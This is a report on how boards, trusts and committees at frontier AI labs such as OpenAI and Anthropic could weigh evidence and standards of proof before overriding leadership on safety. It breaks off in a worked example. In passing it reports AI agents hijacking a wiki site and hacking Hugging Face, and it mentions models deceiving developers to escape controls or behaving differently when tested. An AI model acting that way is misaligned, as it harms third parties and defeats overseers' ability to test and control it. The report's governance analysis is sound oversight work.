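# What evidence should justify overseers overriding a frontier AI lab's leadership on safety

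## Who can overrule a frontier lab's leaders

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. A lab's leadership, meaning the chief executive and senior executives who run it day to day, decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it. Some of those choices put outsiders at risk. A capable enough model can help a stranger break into computer networks or make a weapon, and it can behave in ways that nobody at the lab intended. Every lab has overseers with formal power over its leadership, and at a few labs their job explicitly includes safety. They may be a board of directors, a committee of that board, a nonprofit that controls the company, or a trust that elects directors.

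Overseers usually have to act on incomplete evidence. Most of them do the job part-time, they learn much of what they know from the executives they oversee, and the harm they worry about has often not happened yet. Overseers who act and fail can also lose their positions. OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Four days later Altman was back and most of the directors behind the removal were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). How much evidence overseers should want before they act depends partly on what they can do, which differs a good deal from lab to lab.

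### The bodies, and two kinds of override

In an ordinary American company, the stockholders elect a board of directors. The board has final authority over the business and hires and fires the chief executive, but it leaves nearly everything else to the executives. It can delegate part of its work to a committee of a few directors, and most boards have one for the accounts. A committee has the powers its founding documents give it.

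Directors of an ordinary company work for the financial benefit of its stockholders. A public benefit corporation is a company with a wider duty written into its charter. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that in Delaware, directors of such a company may pursue the stockholders' profit together with the interests of the people the company affects and a stated public mission. This duty gives the public no vote and no right to sue, so a public benefit corporation with no other governance arrangements has the same overseers as any other company.

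A nonprofit or a trust can hold the power to overrule a lab's leaders. A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors owe their duties to its charitable mission, and state attorneys general enforce those duties. If a nonprofit holds the shares that elect a company's board, it controls the company. In a typical trust, trustees hold property for named beneficiaries. A purpose trust has an aim instead of beneficiaries, so its documents have to specify who may complain if the trustees neglect that aim.

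An override is any act in which overseers substitute their own judgment for the leadership's, and it can concern a decision or a person. Overseers who hold back a model until more tests are done have overridden a decision. The executives keep their jobs, and if the tests find no problems, the release is delayed by some weeks. Overseers who suspend a chief executive, or take away that executive's authority over releases, have overridden a person. To hold back a model, overseers need evidence about the model but not evidence of wrongdoing, since an honest and careful executive can still be mistaken about a safeguard. To remove an executive, which is much harder to reverse, they need evidence about the executive's conduct or competence, such as evidence that the executive misled the board or ignored a rule.

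### OpenAI: a committee that can stop a release

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns only about 26% of the equity, so its control depends on a special class of shares, Class N, and on promises OpenAI made in a memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), whose office supervises charities in the state. In return, the attorney general agreed not to object to the restructuring.

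As long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, its board has the "sole power and authority" to appoint the company's directors, and can also remove them. The memorandum gives the Foundation's board no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. The company's own board has that power, so a Foundation board that wanted a new chief executive would have to persuade the company's directors or replace them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to sell itself or change the mission in its charter.

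The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, holds the power over decisions. Under paragraph 11 of the memorandum, it can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The thresholds are the capability levels in OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. The committee therefore does not have to show that a model has crossed a threshold or that anyone broke a rule, and the memorandum sets no standard of proof for it. On safety and security issues, the committee and the company's directors must "consider only the Mission", which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so lost revenue is not a legitimate reason to release a model whose safety is in doubt.

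Paragraph 9 is harder to interpret. It promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, but it is unclear whether a release needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee objects. The memorandum has wording that supports either reading and leaves the details to a contract between the Foundation and the company. In the ordinary process, as Stokel-Walker describes it, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive or a designee decides whether the model is safe enough to release. If the committee must approve that decision, a committee in doubt only has to withhold its consent, and the executives have to convince it. Otherwise, the committee has to find its own grounds for objecting before the release. The same evidence could therefore stop a model under one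 arrangement but not the other. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the relevant terms and explain which actions it counts as "safety and security".

The committee has used its powers. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs it, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay of a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He reported no pushback. His testimony is decent evidence that the power works when the leadership is willing to wait. It is weaker evidence of how the power would work in a dispute, because the public does not know which models the committee delayed or why, and a chief executive who agrees to a delay has not really been overruled.

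The weak point is that the two boards share most of their members. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, as the memorandum requires of the committee's chair. He has the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and to receive the information its directors regularly get. The memorandum called for one more Foundation-only director within a year, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records a matching condition from Delaware, the other state with authority over OpenAI. When Not For Private Gain reviewed the boards in September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Later that month, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as a Foundation director and non-voting observer of the company's board.

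So most of the people who would have to overrule the company also direct it, and they would have to scrutinize plans they may already have approved. The memorandum's remedy is annual training in their separate duties, which seems modest. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thought the settlement stronger than earlier proposals but doubted that directors with a seat on both boards could ignore the prospect of profit. Staffing is also a concern. Robert Bartlett, a professor at Stanford Law School, read the 2025 deal as giving the committee a "pretty active role", according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). An active role requires people who can read test results and follow up on gaps in them. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had any staff of its own for overseeing the company. The memorandum does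 entitle the Foundation to use the company's personnel free of charge, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs, so in principle the Foundation could fix the staffing problem itself.

### Anthropic: a trust that can change the board

Anthropic's outside overseers have nearly the opposite powers. They can change who sits on the board but have no direct say over any particular model. The company listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of stock. The shares that matter most for control are two single shares with no claim on the company's profits.

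| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes, including elections for the board seats that the trust does not fill |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board |
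| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, among them Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* names AI safety first among the kinds of expertise they should bring. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists the four trustees in office in October 2026: Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. None of them made their name in AI safety research. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in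 *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If that is right, the trustees will need someone else to explain what a worrying test result means, and the people best placed to do so work for Anthropic.

The trustees elect and remove four of the seven directors. A majority of directors could then replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei, or order the company to hold back a model. The trust has no other formal power over the business. As Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus expressly gives the trustees no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, goes further, saying the trust can stop company decisions. Both accounts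 can be true if the trust stops them through the directors. Before the listing, at least, the company's charter required Anthropic to notify the trustees in advance of certain steps, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The forum writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, guesses that the notice exists to give the trustees time to act through the directors.

This means that if the trustees think one model needs another month of testing, they can advise, and they can press the directors they chose. If that fails, the remaining step is to replace directors, which overrides people instead of a single decision and calls for a much stronger case than a month's delay does.

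The board itself is better placed to overrule the lab's leaders. It has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The extent of the committee's authority over releases is less clear. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for leadership to defer to the board on such a question. OpenAI's committee, by contrast, has a written power to halt a release.

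Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, chairs the board. She also sits on its nominating and governance committee, which does not have to be independent because the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. In early October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by stockholders. Under the charter then in force, according to loops, the chief executive broke ties except where he had a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would surely be a conflict, but a vote on delaying a model might well not be, in which case he could break the tie. An empty seat could therefore weaken the board's power to impose this milder kind of override.

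### Who can change the trust's own powers

Trustees are in a weaker position than their share class suggests if they can lose their power for using it. Commentators disagree about how vulnerable Anthropic's trustees are to this.

In the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust and its powers, according to its legal architects, who in 2023 called this a failsafe against the trustees. The post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* took its title from that provision, since Anthropic's own description confirmed that a large enough majority could act without the trustees' consent. The post also quotes the architects as saying that the company can enforce the trust, as can groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. A purpose trust needs someone to enforce it, but these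 are odd choices for a trust meant to protect the public from commercial pressure.

In the autumn 2026 charter, loops found no clause that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T share into an ordinary share required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities in several other classes. Any way to dismantle the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

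Lichtenberg reports that the trust's Class T share in the listed company has no expiry date. Mowshowitz, who closely read the parts of the prospectus he judged relevant, finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker says that changing the structure would be very difficult and would require several parties to agree. The front pages of the prospectus set out what the trust's share can do but give no procedure for taking it away, and they give the employees' Class E shares a vote on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier reported a plan for employee stock to serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

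These accounts are more consistent than they first seem. The founders' 50.1% decides general votes, but the trust's control of its four seats is not subject to a general vote, so the founders probably cannot end it without the employees' support. With that support, they probably can. It is unclear from this evidence what exact majorities are required and whether the trustees can veto any part of the process. Anyone relying on the trust as a safeguard should want these terms spelled out.

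If Mowshowitz is right, overseers must make any case against the leadership to the employees as well. OpenAI's staff revolted when the board dismissed Altman, even without the special votes that Anthropic's staff have. If Anthropic's trustees acted on evidence they could not show employees, because it was confidential or hard to follow, the founders and staff might join to reverse the decision. The founders lose their share, though, once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the holding company for 90 days, and the trust would then be the strongest single force in the company.

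### Labs under a parent company or a founder

OpenAI and Anthropic are unusual in having outside overseers with a safety mission. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median company scored 20% on risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A company could have scored 75% by adopting the best practice among its peers on each criterion. Most of the frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores measure what companies have written down, and a firm may be better run than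 its documents suggest. But an overseer can't show that executives broke their own procedure if the procedure is too vague.

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its leaders answer to Alphabet's management, which answers to Alphabet's board. Either can overrule DeepMind on anything, as easily for commercial reasons as for safety, without having to meet a public standard of evidence.

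Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, largely controls who oversees him. He controls about 60% of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, a Reuters report. The same report says Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Directors at a company with a controlling founder can still legally open an inquiry, refuse to approve a plan, or vote to dismiss the chief executive. But a founder with most of the votes can replace those directors, however strong their evidence. In practice, such a board's override will last only if the board persuades the founder, or if someone outside the company, such as a court or a regulator, takes up the case.

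## Kinds of evidence and how much each proves

Suppose a lab releases a model, and a month later a stranger uses it to break into a hospital's computers. The overseers might bring any of four charges: that the model is dangerous, that releasing it was a bad safety decision, that the lab broke a commitment, or that the leadership misled the board. It isn't yet clear which of these, if any, is justified. Each charge needs different proof, and a board that mixes them up can collect a lot of evidence without proving any of them.

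### The four charges

To show that a model is dangerous, overseers need evidence of what it can do or tends to do, and of how well its safeguards hold. A break-in that a stranger carried out using the model is decent evidence, though the stranger might have managed just as well with another tool. Overseers don't have to show that anyone was at fault, because the claim is only about the model.

Whether the executives made a bad safety decision depends on what they knew, or could easily have found out, at the time. If the executives released a model without a fix after testers warned them it could write working attack code, they probably decided badly. If careful tests had found nothing, their decision may have been reasonable even if the release later caused harm. A reckless release that happens to hurt nobody is still a bad decision, and overseers who wait for harm will miss it.

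A broken commitment is usually the easiest charge to prove, because overseers only have to compare a written promise with what the lab did. For example, a lab might promise in its safety framework that outside experts will test a model before release, then never arrange the test. This can now also break the law in California, where the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Only the state's attorney general can sue over a violation, and the penalty can be up to $1 million. Overseers can't prove a broken commitment, though, if the lab wrote only that it "may consider" a measure, wording that Stelling and colleagues often found.

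The hardest claim to prove is that someone misled the board. Suppose the chief executive told the safety committee that testing was complete. The committee has to establish exactly what the chief executive said, that it was false or left out something important, and that the chief executive knew this at the time. Test results can't establish the last point because it concerns the chief executive's state of mind.

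### Where the evidence comes from

Most evidence about a frontier lab comes from inside it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Overseers are in much the same position as those public bodies.

Test results are the most direct evidence of whether a model is dangerous, and finding a dangerous ability proves more than failing to find one. If a tester gets the model to break into a secured computer, the model can do it. If the tester fails, the model may be unable to do it, but the tester may also have given up too early, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. The lab's own staff usually choose the tests, run them and write the summary that overseers read, so a board should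 ask which tests the staff dropped as well as which ones the model passed. Under California's SB 53, large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

Incidents show that a failure can happen in the real world, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens or whose fault it was. Overseers may also hear of them late. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents, which are autonomous AI systems, hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew for months and disclosed it only after independent researchers had revealed it, though the board may have known all along. SB 53 gives a lab 15 days to report a "critical safety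 incident" to the state, but the definition mostly requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception. A lab can therefore keep many near misses to itself, and the board will hear of them only if someone inside decides to report them.

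Emails, minutes, test logs and sign-off forms show who knew what and when. Most date from before anyone expected a dispute, which makes them the best check on people's memories. But whoever compiles a file chooses what goes in it, so thirty damning messages may be the worst thirty out of fifty thousand. The executives' staff run the systems that hold the records, and a director can request documents but has to know what to ask for.

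Executives can testify to more than anyone else, but they also have the most to lose. Staff often see a problem earlier, but each sees only part of the lab, and some have grudges. Many also keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Someone who takes a risk like that is very probably sincere, but can still be wrong about the danger they are reporting.

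Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Whoever is right, her former colleagues may have concluded that it is safer to say nothing, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

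Outside evaluators have expertise that most overseers lack, and their promotions don't depend on the lab's chief executive, but they need the lab to give them access. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI gave two safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days of access. According to Nolan, critics thought METR had too little time and saw too little. Evaluators can find a real problem in six days, but finding none in that time is only weak evidence that none exists.

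From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will strengthen auditors' position by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs. Developers can't make the fee depend on the result, but they can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on site. These audits will mainly show whether a lab followed its framework and the law's disclosure rules, so a lab could pass one and still release a dangerous model.

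Departures from the framework are unusual as evidence because anyone can read what the lab promised, and only what it did is hidden. A departure can be harmless, as when a team replaces a required test with a better one. A series of exceptions that all bring a release forward is more worrying. The leadership can also rewrite the framework, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Removing a rule shortly before a release would therefore leave a public record that overseers can follow up.

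### Adding up the reports

Few of these sources settle a charge alone. To combine them, overseers can ask how much likelier each piece of evidence would be if the charge were true than if it were false. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence if the charge is true) ÷ P(evidence if the charge is false)

Suppose 60% of chief executives who mislead their boards would at some point draw a certain kind of complaint from a senior researcher, and 20% of honest ones would too. The complaint is then three times as likely (60 ÷ 20) for a chief executive who misleads the board as for an honest one. It counts against the chief executive, but less than it might seem to, because many honest leaders also draw such complaints.

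Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, works most simply with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the overseers start with a 10% probability that the charge is true, or odds of 1 to 9. One report with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Two more independent reports with the same ratio would raise them to 27 to 9, or 75%.

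| Reports received | Probability if the reports are independent | Probability if all repeat one source |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 25% | 25% |
| Two | 50% | 25% |
| Three | 75% | 25% |

The right-hand column stays at 25% because a repeated story adds no evidence. Two colleagues who merely pass on what the first researcher told them would do so whether or not the researcher was right, so their reports each have a ratio of 1. Many real cases fall in between. Three people on the same team may have seen some things for themselves and heard the rest from each other. If the later two reports each have a ratio of 1.5, the probability ends at about 43%.

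Before counting reports, overseers should find out how each person learned what they reported. The memo that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the board in 2023 was weaker evidence because much of its material came from one colleague.

Nobody can measure these ratios precisely, and the result depends heavily on the starting probability. From a prior of 2% instead of 10%, the same three independent reports raise the probability to only about 36%. The calculation is still useful, mainly because it makes overseers ask how often they would hear such complaints about a good chief executive. At a lab with thousands of employees and constant pressure to release models, they would probably hear them quite often. The ratio also depends on the allegation. An email showing that someone skipped a required test is strong evidence of a broken commitment, weaker evidence of a bad decision,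 and hardly any evidence that the model is dangerous. How high the probability must be before overseers act depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Why misleading the overseers is so serious

There is a good argument that evidence that leadership misled the board is the most serious kind, because it makes everything else the overseers know less reliable. Suppose a board thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. An honest and competent chief executive would call a safe model safe 90% of the time, and would mistakenly call a dangerous one safe 10% of the time. Hearing from such an executive that the model is safe should lower the board's estimate to about 1%.

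But if the chief executive would say the same thing either way, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the estimate should have stayed at 10%. A board that discovers this has to raise its estimate about eightfold, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. It also has to reassess the other assurances it accepted from that person, and perhaps summaries that the person's subordinates wrote. A bad safety decision usually doesn't require the board to revise its other beliefs.

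How much a chief executive's lie weakens the board's oversight depends on what else the board can check. A board with its own technical staff and regular reports from outside evaluators loses one source among several. OpenAI's safety committee could lose much more, because its parent foundation has no publicly known staff of its own for overseeing the company. The subject of the lie matters too. A lie about a personal investment gives the board a reason to check the test results, but it is not enough to show that anyone falsified them.

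Before overseers conclude that someone deceived them, they have to consider innocent explanations such as carelessness. Executives deal with hundreds of matters and forget to mention some of them. If they are merely careless, though, some of the omissions should hide good news. Suppose five omissions all hid something that would have delayed a release. If each omission were equally likely to hide good or bad news, the chance of that would be 1 in 32. The real chance would be higher, because people tend to forget inconvenient things without meaning to. An executive who later notices an omission and corrects it unprompted also looks much more innocent than one who waits for the board to find out.

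Honest people often remember meetings differently, so conflicting recollections are almost worthless as evidence. A director may recall a promise to delay the model, for example, while the chief executive recalls a promise to think about it. Minutes or a follow-up email can settle the disagreement. Conflicting written assurances to different directors in the same week are much harder to explain by faulty memory.

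Sometimes it is unclear whether the executive had a duty to tell the board. Silence is misleading only if the board had reason to expect to be told. If nobody ever told the leadership to report skipped tests to the board, an executive who kept quiet about one may have thought it routine. Overseers can easily fix this by writing down what they want to know and how soon, which makes any later silence much stronger evidence that the executive misled them.

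Overseers could borrow a test from SB 53. The California law bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts any statement "made in good faith and [...] reasonable under the circumstances". A statement must meet both conditions, so a sincere assurance that nobody checked would not be exempt. The ban probably doesn't cover what executives tell their own company's board. Because it applies to statements, it probably doesn't cover saying nothing at all either.

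Even if an innocent explanation is correct, the board didn't learn about the skipped test and may not learn about the next one. Overseers can reasonably use fairly weak evidence to demand direct access to test results, because they only have to show that the reporting failed. Before calling the chief executive dishonest, they have to rule out the innocent explanations fairly thoroughly.

### How staff evidence reaches overseers

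If the leadership might be misleading the board, the board needs to hear from other people in the lab. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It bars frontier developers from punishing them for certain disclosures if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

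The act sets no numerical threshold for "reasonable cause". The employee needs facts that would lead a sensible person to the same belief, and stays protected if that belief turns out to be wrong. A protected report can therefore be reasonable but false, so it gives overseers good reason to investigate but seldom enough reason to remove anyone.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds several gaps in the act's protections. The act leaves unclear which employees are "covered", which could mean everyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. Any employee can rely on California's older general whistleblower law to report a breach of the act, but only covered employees have the new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. Contractors and outside evaluators have neither protection, although labs rely on them for safety testing.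 Oddly, an employee who fears a disaster must also judge whether it might kill more than 50 people when deciding whether to report it.

Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. Covered employees can use it if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It has no duty to share a report with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in it, but the act does not expressly forbid the company from doing so.

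The channel is valuable because it gives directors a source that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. But a lab might release a model within weeks, so a board should probably ask to see urgent reports immediately rather than wait for the quarterly update. The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, and notes that nothing explicitly stops them from trying. If identified, a person who reported in good faith but without reasonable cause would have no claim under the new protection.

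An employee who sues has a fairly favourable burden of proof. According to FindLaw's text of the provision, the employee must show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a negligible amount for a frontier lab.

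Employees may take the greatest risk when they contact the overseers with an explicit safety mission. The act protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem. A company's own directors arguably have authority over everyone in it. Anthropic's trustees have no authority over any employee, so a researcher who wrote to one of them might well have no protection. The same doubt applies to a director who sits only on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at LawAI whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations. For that reason, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 probably couldn't claim whistleblower status. Labs could remove the doubt about trustees and foundation directors by promising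 in writing not to punish anyone who contacts them.

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, takes effect only in January 2027, and lawmakers removed its whistleblower protections before it was finalized, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The state's general whistleblower law is already in force and in some ways better than California's. That law, published by the New York State Senate as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers current and former employees and individual contractors. They need only reasonably believe that a practice breaks the law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the law sets no minimum number of deaths. Before going to a public body, they normally have to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow time for a correction. They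 can skip that step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if they reasonably believe the supervisor would conceal the evidence or already knows and won't act.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum protection for people who report breaches of EU law. It has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The reporter needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true at the time of reporting. If the reporter suffers detriment at work, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did. Reporters can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Unlike the American laws, the directive does not protect reports of dangers that no rule covers.

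European staff can also report anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Reports go to the AI Office, the body within the Commission that enforces the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, so the lab's overseers may never see them. But the directive also protects shareholders and non-executive board members. In Europe, a director who has evidence against the leadership and can't persuade the rest of the board can therefore take it to the authorities with the same protection as an employee.

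## Standards of proof and the cost of each mistake

Overseers who decide on incomplete evidence will sometimes be wrong. They can make a mistaken override, acting against leaders whose conduct was acceptable, or a missed override, failing to act against leaders whose conduct was dangerous. Demanding more evidence reduces mistaken overrides but increases missed ones. A standard of proof settles this trade-off by setting how probable a charge must be to justify a particular action. A board doesn't have to adopt a court's standard, but courts have worked on this problem for much longer, and much of their reasoning applies to boards.

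### Four legal standards

Reasonable suspicion is the weakest standard that matters here. American police need it to stop someone briefly and ask questions. An officer must be able to point to specific facts that suggest a crime, not just a hunch, but the person may still be more likely innocent than guilty. Reasonable suspicion allows the officer to investigate further, but it isn't enough for a court to rule against someone in a lawsuit or send them to prison.

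Preponderance of the evidence means that a claim is more likely true than false. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) confirmed it as the default in American civil cases, where it splits the risk of error about equally between the two sides. The workers in that case, a dispute over overtime pay, wanted their employer to face a higher standard, partly because it controlled much of the evidence. The court refused because employers also hold most of the evidence in discrimination cases, where preponderance applies. By the same reasoning, a board doesn't need to be more or less sure of a charge just because the lab's executives hold most of the records.

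Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard. Commentators often put it at around 75%, but courts have not settled on a number. The government must meet it before taking away someone's citizenship or ending a parent's rights. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court also required it for committing someone indefinitely to a mental hospital. Commitment takes away people's liberty and often damages their reputation, so the court thought preponderance too weak. But it rejected the criminal standard, partly because doctors keep reviewing the patient and can correct a mistake, and partly because psychiatrists can rarely be certain that someone will be dangerous. Both reasons apply to frontier labs, because overseers can easily reverse some of their own decisions, and a forecast of what a model will do can seldom be as certain as a finding about what a person did.

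Criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) report that courts have discouraged attempts to define this standard, although American prosecutors must meet it on every element of an offence. The choice of standard can decide a case, as *In re Winship* (1970) shows. A 12-year-old boy was accused of stealing $112 from a woman's pocketbook and faced up to six years in a training school. The trial judge acknowledged that the proof might not remove reasonable doubt, but New York law required only a preponderance of the evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the boy was entitled to the criminal standard.

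The law does not settle how sure a board should be before calling a chief executive dishonest. *Addington* notes that some jurisdictions require clear and convincing evidence of fraud, to protect the defendant's reputation. But *E.M.D. Sales* lists securities fraud among the claims for which a preponderance of the evidence is enough.

Whatever standard of proof a board chooses, it should apply that standard to the whole charge. Suppose directors are 80% sure that an executive made a statement, 80% sure that it was false and 80% sure that the executive knew it was false. If the three points are independent, the directors should be only 51% sure that the executive misled them (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The points are usually related, so the figure may well be higher, but it can't exceed 80%.

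### Where the threshold comes from

In *Burden of Proof*, Louis Kaplow writes that earlier scholarship paid surprisingly little attention to why standards of proof should be as strict as they are. Justice Harlan addressed the question in a separate opinion in *Winship*, arguing that the standard should depend on how bad each mistake is, since a stricter one frees more guilty people and a looser one convicts more innocent people. He cited "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process", a 1968 article by the law professor John Kaplan that expressed this idea as a formula.

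MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, a set of teaching notes on the article, gives Kaplan's rule. Let p be the probability that the defendant is guilty, Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di the harm of convicting an innocent one. The expected cost of acquitting is p × Dg, and the expected cost of convicting is (1 − p) × Di. The jury should convict when acquitting would cost more:

p × Dg > (1 − p) × Di

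Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > Di ÷ (Di + Dg)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the civil standard. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, reaches the same figure for murder and compares it to the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer.

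The formula needs one change for overseers, because their actions usually prevent only part of the harm. A board that removes a chief executive can't recall a model that strangers have already downloaded, and the successor may make some of the same decisions. So let W be the cost of a mistaken override, M the harm if the charge is true and nobody acts, and e the share of that harm that the action would prevent. If the charge is true, acting saves eM. If it is false, acting costs W. Overseers should act when

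p × e × M > (1 − p) × W

or, after the same rearrangement, when

p > W ÷ (W + eM)

For the removal of an executive, W would include the unfairness to that person, the loss of staff who quit in protest, and the authority the board loses if it has to back down. M includes harm to people outside the company. The threshold rises with W and falls as M or e grows. A drastic action that would prevent little harm therefore needs very strong evidence, even if the charge is serious.

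### A worked example

Suppose a senior executive is accused of hiding safety problems. The overseers can open an inquiry, reassign the executive to a job with no authority over safety, or remove the executive from the company. Set M at 100. The inputs are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Response | W | e | Expected gain over doing nothing | Beats doing nothing when p is above |
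|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 1 | 0.2 | 20p − 1(1 − p) = 21p − 1 | 1/21, about 5% |
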